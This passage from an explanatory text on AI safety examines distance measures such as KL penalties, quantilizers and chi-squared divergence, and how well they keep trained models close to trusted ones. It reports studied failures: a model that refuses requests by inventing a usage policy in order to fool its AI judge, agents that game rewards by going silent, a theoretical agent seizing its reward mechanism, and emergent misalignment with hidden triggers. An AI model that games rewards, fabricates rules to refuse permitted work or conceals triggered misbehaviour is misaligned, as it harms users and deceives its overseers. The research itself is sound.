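Here $x$ is the file that compresses to the smaller size, and $xy$ is one file followed by the other. If two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together, the distance is 500/1,200, or about 0.42. Li and colleagues used this approach to build a family tree of 20 mammals from their mitochondrial DNA and a tree of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The language groupings largely matched those of linguists.

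A compressor can miss patterns, though. A short program can print the digits of π, but standard compressors can't shorten them significantly. Two files containing different stretches of π would therefore look unrelated, even though a short program can turn either into the other. The same could happen with two programs that do the same job in very different code.

### Similar programs with opposite goals

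Even if we could compute information distance exactly, it wouldn't show whether two programs have similar goals. Suppose a program chooses the actions that maximise a utility function, and a copy maximises the negative of that function. A short instruction to flip one sign turns either program into the other. If the instruction takes 100 bits and the original program contains a billion bits of information, the normalised distance between the two programs is 0.0000001. By contrast, the STARC distance between a reward function and its negative is the largest possible.

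By the universality theorem, information distance is small whenever any effective comparison finds two objects similar, so it is also small for objects that are otherwise similar but differ in one crucial respect. Bennett and colleagues treat this as an advantage in recognising pictures. The positive and negative prints of a photo differ at every point, but people see them as similar, and the information distance between them is small. It is also small between two programs that differ only in a sign, even though the sign may matter more than everything else in the code if the program controls something important.

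Programs with the same behaviour can also be far apart. If we attach nine million random bits to a one-million-bit program that never uses them, the new program behaves identically, but its normalised distance from the original can be about 0.9.

Information distance also ignores computing time. A large number is close to the list of its prime factors, because a short program can find the factors by trying every possibility, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

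### Similar algorithms in decision theory

Some decision theories need a notion of similarity between algorithms. In *functional decision theory*, an agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that other agents may also be running, and picks the output with the best overall results. Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent facing an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice, and 3 is better than 1.

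The best choice is harder to determine when the other player's algorithm is only similar to the agent's. If the other player will match the agent's choice with probability $p$, whichever choice the agent makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3p$ and defecting has one of $5-4p$, so cooperating is better when $p$ is above 5/7. But this comparison requires a value for $p$. Rewriting a program in another language shouldn't change $p$, while flipping a sign could reduce it to zero. Agreement on most other problems isn't enough to determine $p$ either, because the two algorithms might still differ on this one.

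In 2018, four or five alignment researchers spent a couple of hours trying to sort algorithms into classes of conceptually similar ones. They used a known correspondence between programs and proofs to restate the problem as deciding when two proofs use the same ideas. They proposed that changing a small fraction of a proof, while keeping it valid, leaves its main ideas the same. Two proofs would then be similar if a chain of such edits connects them.

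The proposal fails if a theorem has both a long proof A and a completely different one-line proof B. Adding B to the end of A is a small edit. We can then delete A a line at a time, starting from its last line. The proof stays valid because B proves the theorem by itself. If each edit can change at most 1% of the lines, we can continue until 99 lines remain. One of them is B, and the proof doesn't need the other 98. This chain of edits therefore puts A in the same class as a proof that relies only on B.

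The same trick works on programs. We can add a short routine that solves the problem by another method, use its answer, and then gradually delete the original code.

Chaining small edits fails because many small changes can add up to a large one. Counting the edits would make a long chain mean a large distance, but it would also put a long proof far from a concise version of the same argument, and two proofs that differ in one crucial line close together. To do better, we would have to decide which lines contain the important ideas, and for agents, that decision can depend on what we value.

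## Keeping a system close to a trusted policy

Nobody can yet measure whether two algorithms have similar goals, so developers often settle for keeping a model's behaviour close to that of a version people trust. This is the main safety use of distance measures, and the best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The reward function only approximates what people want, so a model that optimises it hard enough will exploit its errors.

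To limit this, developers can subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a base policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a KL penalty as typical of RLHF. The base policy is often the same model before reinforcement learning, when it has only learned to imitate good answers.

### What the KL penalty does

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base policy's probability of answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

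$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

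$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$, which makes the KL divergence zero. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the same identity to measure the shortfall from imperfect training, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the ideal one.

Suppose an assistant's answers are good, poor or catastrophic with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, as in the earlier example. The reward function correctly scores good answers 1 and poor ones 0, but mistakenly scores catastrophic ones 5.

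| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Good | Poor | Catastrophic | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.204 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.011 | 0.801 | 5.07 |

The penalty controls how far the policy exploits the mistake in the reward function without correcting it. Even at $\beta=2$, where good answers have become noticeably more common, catastrophes are eight times as likely as before.

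Kang also notes that if all rewards are between $-B$ and $B$, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2B/\beta}$ in either direction. An answer that is impossible under the base policy therefore stays impossible. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. The practical question is therefore how much more common a rare answer can become.

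### What a KL budget allows

Instead of choosing a penalty weight, a developer can set a budget, meaning a maximum KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose a harmful event has probability $p$ under the base policy and $q$ under the new one. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the policies is at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy can reach this minimum by scaling up every answer that involves the event and scaling down all the others.

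If the event has a base probability of one in a million, a budget of 10 nats lets its probability rise to about 0.76. A budget of 1 nat allows about 0.095, and 0.01 nats allows 0.0016, which is still 1,600 times the base probability. Starting from a rarer event helps surprisingly little. An event with a base probability of one in a billion can still reach 0.52 within 10 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities.

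Limiting the largest probability ratio gives much stronger protection, and two simple methods do this. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can be returned only if it is among the $n$ draws, so it becomes at most $n$ times as likely. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $f$ of the base policy's answers. Each answer in that fraction becomes $1/f$ times as likely and the rest never appear, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is $\ln(1/f)$.

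For best-of-n, suppose no two answers have the same reward and each has a tiny probability. If a share $u$ of the base policy's answers score below a given answer, best-of-n makes that answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, because the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Method | KL (nats) | Largest ratio | Most that a one-in-a-million event can reach |
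|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Any policy within 6.9 nats | 6.9 | no general limit | 55% |

The quantilizer and the worst policy in the last row are equally far from the base policy in KL divergence, but the worst policy makes the rare event about 550 times as likely as the quantilizer does. A ratio limit also applies to every kind of harm at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. Under the quantilizer in the table, the expected amount of any harm is at most 1,000 times the amount under the base policy. If the base policy already does serious harm once in every 1,000 answers, this limit would allow serious harm in every answer.

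### Over-optimisation curves

KL divergence became a common measure of how hard a system had optimised its reward partly because it predicts average performance quite well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

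The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-n formula, the score returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence where it peaked. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this takes about 7.4 times. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

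These curves don't make KL divergence a general measure of optimisation, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, while a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty did no better than those trained without it, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings.

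A newer study asks how far it is worth going with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy with a budget of $k$ nats, which learns from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{k,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

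over the base policy, where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Both parts have a simple explanation. Shifting a bell curve by $s$ standard deviations costs $s^2/2$ nats, so $k$ nats buy a shift of $\sqrt{2k}$. And since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, even perfect data can only help the policy find the best of about $2pM$ relevant ones. The highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

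Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew very slowly with the amount of data, $M$. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. But a curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the comparisons were noisy, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact $\sqrt{\ln M}$ formula.

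Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget at roughly $\ln(pM)$. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, all relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), the budget is 12.6 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 93%. Best-of-n sampling with $n=8{,}192$, the largest value in their experiments, would keep the same event below 1%. The budget that maximises average reward can therefore be far too large to prevent rare disasters, unless the method also limits individual probability ratios.

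### When the base policy is only an imitation

So far, we have measured distance from the base policy, which is usually a model trained to imitate the people whose behaviour we trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the difference between the model and those people can matter.

The simplest problem is that KL divergence breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some harmful action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.01 nats in the direction that imitation training reduces, but infinite in the other. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is then infinitely far from the trusted policy in that other direction, even though it is at distance zero from the imitator and training brought the imitator within about 0.01 nats of the trusted policy.

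The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests that better imitation would not solve this. They consider an ideal imitator that takes every possible program as a hypothesis about how people behave. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and the imitator updates the weights as it watches people act. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, an uncomputable ideal of reasoning from data.

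Suppose an event $E$ occurs for the first time, so the imitator has never seen how people respond to it. For any utility function $U$ and any target value $v$ below the highest achievable value, the theorem states that some policy exceeds $v$ while staying within about

$$\big(d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)\big)\ln 2\ \text{ nats}$$

of the imitator from then on. Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, $d$ is a constant, and $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. (The published statement divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

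For each program that predicts human behaviour, the proof builds a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then pursues $U$ almost optimally. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions before $E$, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. Once $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the near-optimal behaviour at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its probability. Switching to this behaviour adds at most $\Delta\ln2$ nats to the agent's divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues afterwards. If the instructions take 30 bits, the added divergence is at most 21 nats.

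This is a problem when maximising $U$ is dangerous. For example, an agent might be able to get the most reward by seizing control of the reward mechanism. People would never do this, but the imitator can't rule it out in a situation it has never seen. The agent can also save its budget by following the base policy closely until a suitable event occurs. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

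The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and real models only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction. Current systems therefore may not behave this way. The constant $d$ also depends on the programming language. Still, the argument makes a fixed lifetime budget look much less safe than its size might suggest.

Limiting total variation distance instead has a different weakness. Cohen and colleagues prove that the reward-maximising policy then increases the probability only of optimal actions, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. All moved probability counts equally towards the limit, so the agent moves it to whatever earns the most reward. With a limit of 0.01, that means giving a 1% chance to a plan that the trusted policy would never follow. A finite KL limit would rule this plan out if the base policy were perfect. A small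 enough total variation limit still limits the probability of disaster, but it also limits the agent's improvement over the base policy to the same small fraction of the reward range.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was a separate model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the agent's total divergence from the base policy within 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

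The agents learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the sentiment model gave the empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was a reliable reward. The agents with a budget of 20 nats used much of it near the start to establish the silence, and continuing it then used little more. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. The agents with a budget of 10 nats followed the same strategy with moderate success.

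| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 20-nat agents | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| Base policy against 10-nat agents | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

(GPT-3.5 judged all the comparisons.)

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of conversations without increasing the KL budget, empty replies became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat ones. The average KL divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. They therefore recommend that developers think about total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

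The team also argues that the agents were further from real human conversation than from the base model. If an agent always stays silent and is within 10 nats of the base model, then the base model gives silence a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. It seems unlikely that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time. By the earlier calculation, a behaviour that appears in 76% of conversations could have a base probability of one in a million.

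The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely show while diverging little from the imitator's policy. The team acknowledges that it doesn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The experiment also had only three 20-nat runs and four 10-nat runs, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned to get much less reward than the others.

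### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy, and assigns each action its lowest probability under any of them. For example, if an action has probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under three hypotheses, the imitator assigns it 0.

If the trusted policy is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the trusted policy, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. With a suitable threshold for the set, the trusted policy stays in it forever with high probability.

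The pessimistic imitator has several costs:

- Its probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because the hypotheses disagree. It uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the total is 0.5 at some step, any agent that insists on acting must spend at least $\ln2$, or 0.69 nats, on that step alone.
- The threshold has to be lower than the true policy's starting weight. If the shortest program for that policy takes 1,000 bits, its weight is $2^{-1000}$, so the set may have to include a huge number of hypotheses.
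- Requests for help become rarer over time, but they needn't ever stop.
- Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. A collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant hypotheses.

Any penalty that keeps an agent close to human behaviour also limits how far it can exceed human ability, whichever imitator the developer uses.

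### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty isn't safe, even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy, if the reward function occasionally has enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's safety depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reward under the base policy exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every $t$ above 1. The average reward is then 2, and the probability of a reward above a million is $10^{-12}$. If a new policy raises this probability to 0.001 and scales the rest down slightly, its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.02 nats. Rewards above a million average 2 million, so the change raises the average reward from 2 to about 2,000.

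Now suppose the reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that it exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. By the formula for the optimal policy, the best use of a KL budget is to multiply each probability by an exponential of the reward. This produces another exponential distribution with a larger mean $m$, whose KL divergence from the original is $m-1-\ln m$ nats. The same budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a mean of at most about 1.21.

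The difference comes from how quickly large rewards become rare. Giving a probability of $c/t$ to rewards above $t$ adds at least about $c$ to the mean. If the base policy gives those rewards probability $p$, the KL divergence is roughly $(c/t)\log(1/p)$. Under the exponential distribution, $\log(1/p)$ grows as fast as $t$, so the divergence doesn't shrink. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, it grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ increases. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove that, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the high rewards are errors, these policies may be no more useful than the base policy. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every penalty weight.

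Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent, and the true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward function is exactly right except on mediocre answers, whose utility is between −1 and 1. For those answers, the reward function adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards will then mostly come from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for an extremely high reward brings the average utility back to zero.

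Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The language model gave the best of these such a low probability that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme errors. But the results suggest that the over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' curves has a cause other than heavy tails, such as a dependence between the error and the true utility.

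Heavy tails seem more likely with rewards from outside a language model, such as trading profits. A developer could prevent this failure by capping the reward, but an agent with capped profits would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Chi-squared divergence between visited states

Penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence could discourage extreme changes more strongly. Suppose the probability of a reward above a million rises from $10^{-12}$ to 0.001. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared penalty for this reason. They also recommend comparing the situations that the two policies reach, not just their actions.

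"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. On other states and actions, the two rewards may differ by any amount. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people are driving. But self-driving cars trained in a simulator to maximise it learned to block a motorway's entrance ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while everyone on the ramps waited.

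Let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Let $\chi^2$ be the divergence between the states and actions that the new policy visits and those that the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

This follows because, as discussed earlier, chi-squared divergence limits how many standard deviations any average can move. We can split the proxy reward into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's, and its average can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of its own standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

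For instance, suppose the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. The error can explain at most 0.6 of this, so the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence were 4, the error could explain the whole rise, and the bound would no longer guarantee any improvement. A developer also has to estimate the correlation, even though nobody can fully write down the true reward.

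Comparing visited states matters because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty averages the difference in actions over steps, so it can stay small while the patient's condition gets worse. Comparing actions and comparing visited states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

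Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each penalty in five environments. Since they couldn't calculate the divergence between visited states directly, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and used its output to estimate the probability ratios. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions visited | Chi-squared, states and actions visited |
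|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

All the penalties prevented the worst failures. For glucose control, penalising differences in visited states worked much better than penalising differences in actions, which gave no improvement over the base policy. Switching from KL to chi-squared usually helped less than switching from actions to visited states, except in the tomato game. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states alone gave the best result, −10.24.

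These results use the best weight for each type of penalty, which the team identified using the true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way. Chi-squared penalties on visited states also worked well over a wider range of weights, which may be their more important advantage.

### Whether developers still use KL penalties

Recent research is divided on whether the KL penalty is worth keeping. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained language models against AI judges without the penalty because adding it hadn't improved performance (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

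One of their models learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This strategy fooled the judge whose verdicts were treated as correct. The trained model beat an earlier Gemini model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, where a different AI model judged the answers. A penalty strong enough to prevent such a strategy might also prevent useful learning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the judges need to become more robust.

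For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the reward is harder to exploit and the case for a penalty is weaker. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that a small model averaged 53.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found a clearer trade-off in models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the models learned reasoning tasks faster, but their performance later declined and they did worse on general benchmarks.

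Other researchers keep the penalty but update the base policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty increasingly dominated long training runs and slowed learning, so it periodically replaced the base policy with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same to stop the model changing too abruptly. These are research experiments, and the leading AI companies may train their models differently.

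Moving the base policy during training can keep training stable, but it loses most of the safety benefit. Suppose a harmful behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million, and each of ten stages makes it up to four times as likely. After the tenth stage, it can be certain. The KL divergences of the ten stages then add up to only about 1.6 nats, mostly from the last stage, while the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original model. The penalty can protect against this only if developers keep measuring it from the originally trusted model.

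## What a small distance from a safe model does and does not guarantee

The strongest evidence is that a small distance from the originally trusted model predicts little loss of old skills. The evidence that it also predicts few harmful changes in behaviour is much weaker.

### Forgetting and KL divergence

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a distance that predicts how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can.

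For each task, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Among models equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of their old ability.

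To find out why, the team needed a task small enough to repeat many times. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions gave perfect accuracy. When they plotted the lost accuracy on clothing against $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\|\text{fine-tuned})$, averaged over the digit images, both training methods followed the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation, compared with 71% in the language models, where both quantities were noisier.

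Other distances did worse in the digit experiment:

| Distance from the base model | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 96% |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 56% |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 58% |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |
| Activations, Euclidean | 55% |

The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because the team computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, where Fisher length should track KL divergence. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

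### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the base model is given a 4 and assigns even digits a total probability of 0.8, including 0.01 for "0". One perfect policy drops the odd digits and keeps the even ones in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the base, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\|\text{base})$, is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats. Another perfect policy always answers "0", and its divergence is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6 nats.

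Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends towards the first policy. Supervised fine-tuning can end up at the second if the supplied labels happen to be "0". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with all-or-nothing rewards and some technical conditions, a standard reinforcement learning method converges to whichever perfect policy has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\|\text{base})$.

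This is the opposite direction from the best predictor in the table. In the predictor's direction, both perfect policies are infinitely far from the base, because they give zero probability to odd digits that the base allows. Real networks never quite reach zero probability, and both directions predicted forgetting well, but the theorem doesn't fully explain the curve.

The team also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it uses the model's own answers (*on-policy* data) or because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods, one for each combination of these two factors. The two on-policy methods forgot less and moved less in KL divergence, whether or not they used wrong answers. Howard Chen and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that on-policy data, rather than an explicit KL penalty, explains why reinforcement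 learning forgets less.

The best evidence that KL divergence itself affects forgetting comes from an intervention in the digit task. The researchers calculated which perfect policy was nearest to the base model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from that policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. But nobody knows why a large KL divergence on the new task damages old skills, and the experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

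### Closeness on the wrong inputs

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. Some used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model might already have seen them in training. The team instead trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and reading financial charts. These tasks were unfamiliar to the base model, and it did poorly on them. In this setup, reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. A KL penalty measured on the current task's inputs did not reduce the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

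They also prove a bound that uses the old task's inputs. Let $B$ be the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old policy's answers. Then

$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac12 H\bar D}$$

The bound comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL divergence of a whole answer, which by the chain rule is $H\bar D$, the number of tokens times the average divergence per token. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 100 points, which is the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

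The KL divergence on the new task can replace $\bar D$ only if the old and new tasks have similar inputs. If the old task includes prompts that never occur in the new one, the divergence on the new task does not limit forgetting.

This doesn't contradict the curve in the digit experiment. A network's changes on digits can vary regularly with its changes on clothing, even though nothing guarantees that they will. But a curve fitted on one pair of tasks may not hold for another, so measuring the divergence on a sample of old prompts is safer, if one is available.

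Luo and colleagues propose penalising changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that these weights have the most effect on old behaviour. They report less forgetting in models of three sizes. The method is useful in practice but doesn't guarantee that old behaviour is preserved, because a weight can move a long way for other reasons.

### Narrow training with broad effects

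Forgetting is a gradual loss of average performance. A developer worried about safety also needs to know whether a model has acquired a new harmful tendency. Two discoveries from 2025 show that closeness on the training task can be a very poor predictor of this.

The first is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original model almost never did, and 6% on a wider set. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security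 class.

An output distance measured on questions that draw out the misaligned answers would have revealed the change. If the original model gives misaligned answers 0.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 20%, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's answers from the original's is at least 0.88 nats. But a developer who had fine-tuned a model on code would have had little reason to ask it about dictators. The team also made a version that was misaligned only when a trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, its answers would have looked normal even on those questions.

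A small distance in weights does not guarantee safety either. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 update of about 19,000 numbers to a single weight matrix. They also trained models to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, by adding a KL penalty on unrelated prompts. The broadly misaligned models fitted the training examples with a smaller weight change than these narrow ones, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller change would have chosen the more broadly misaligned one.

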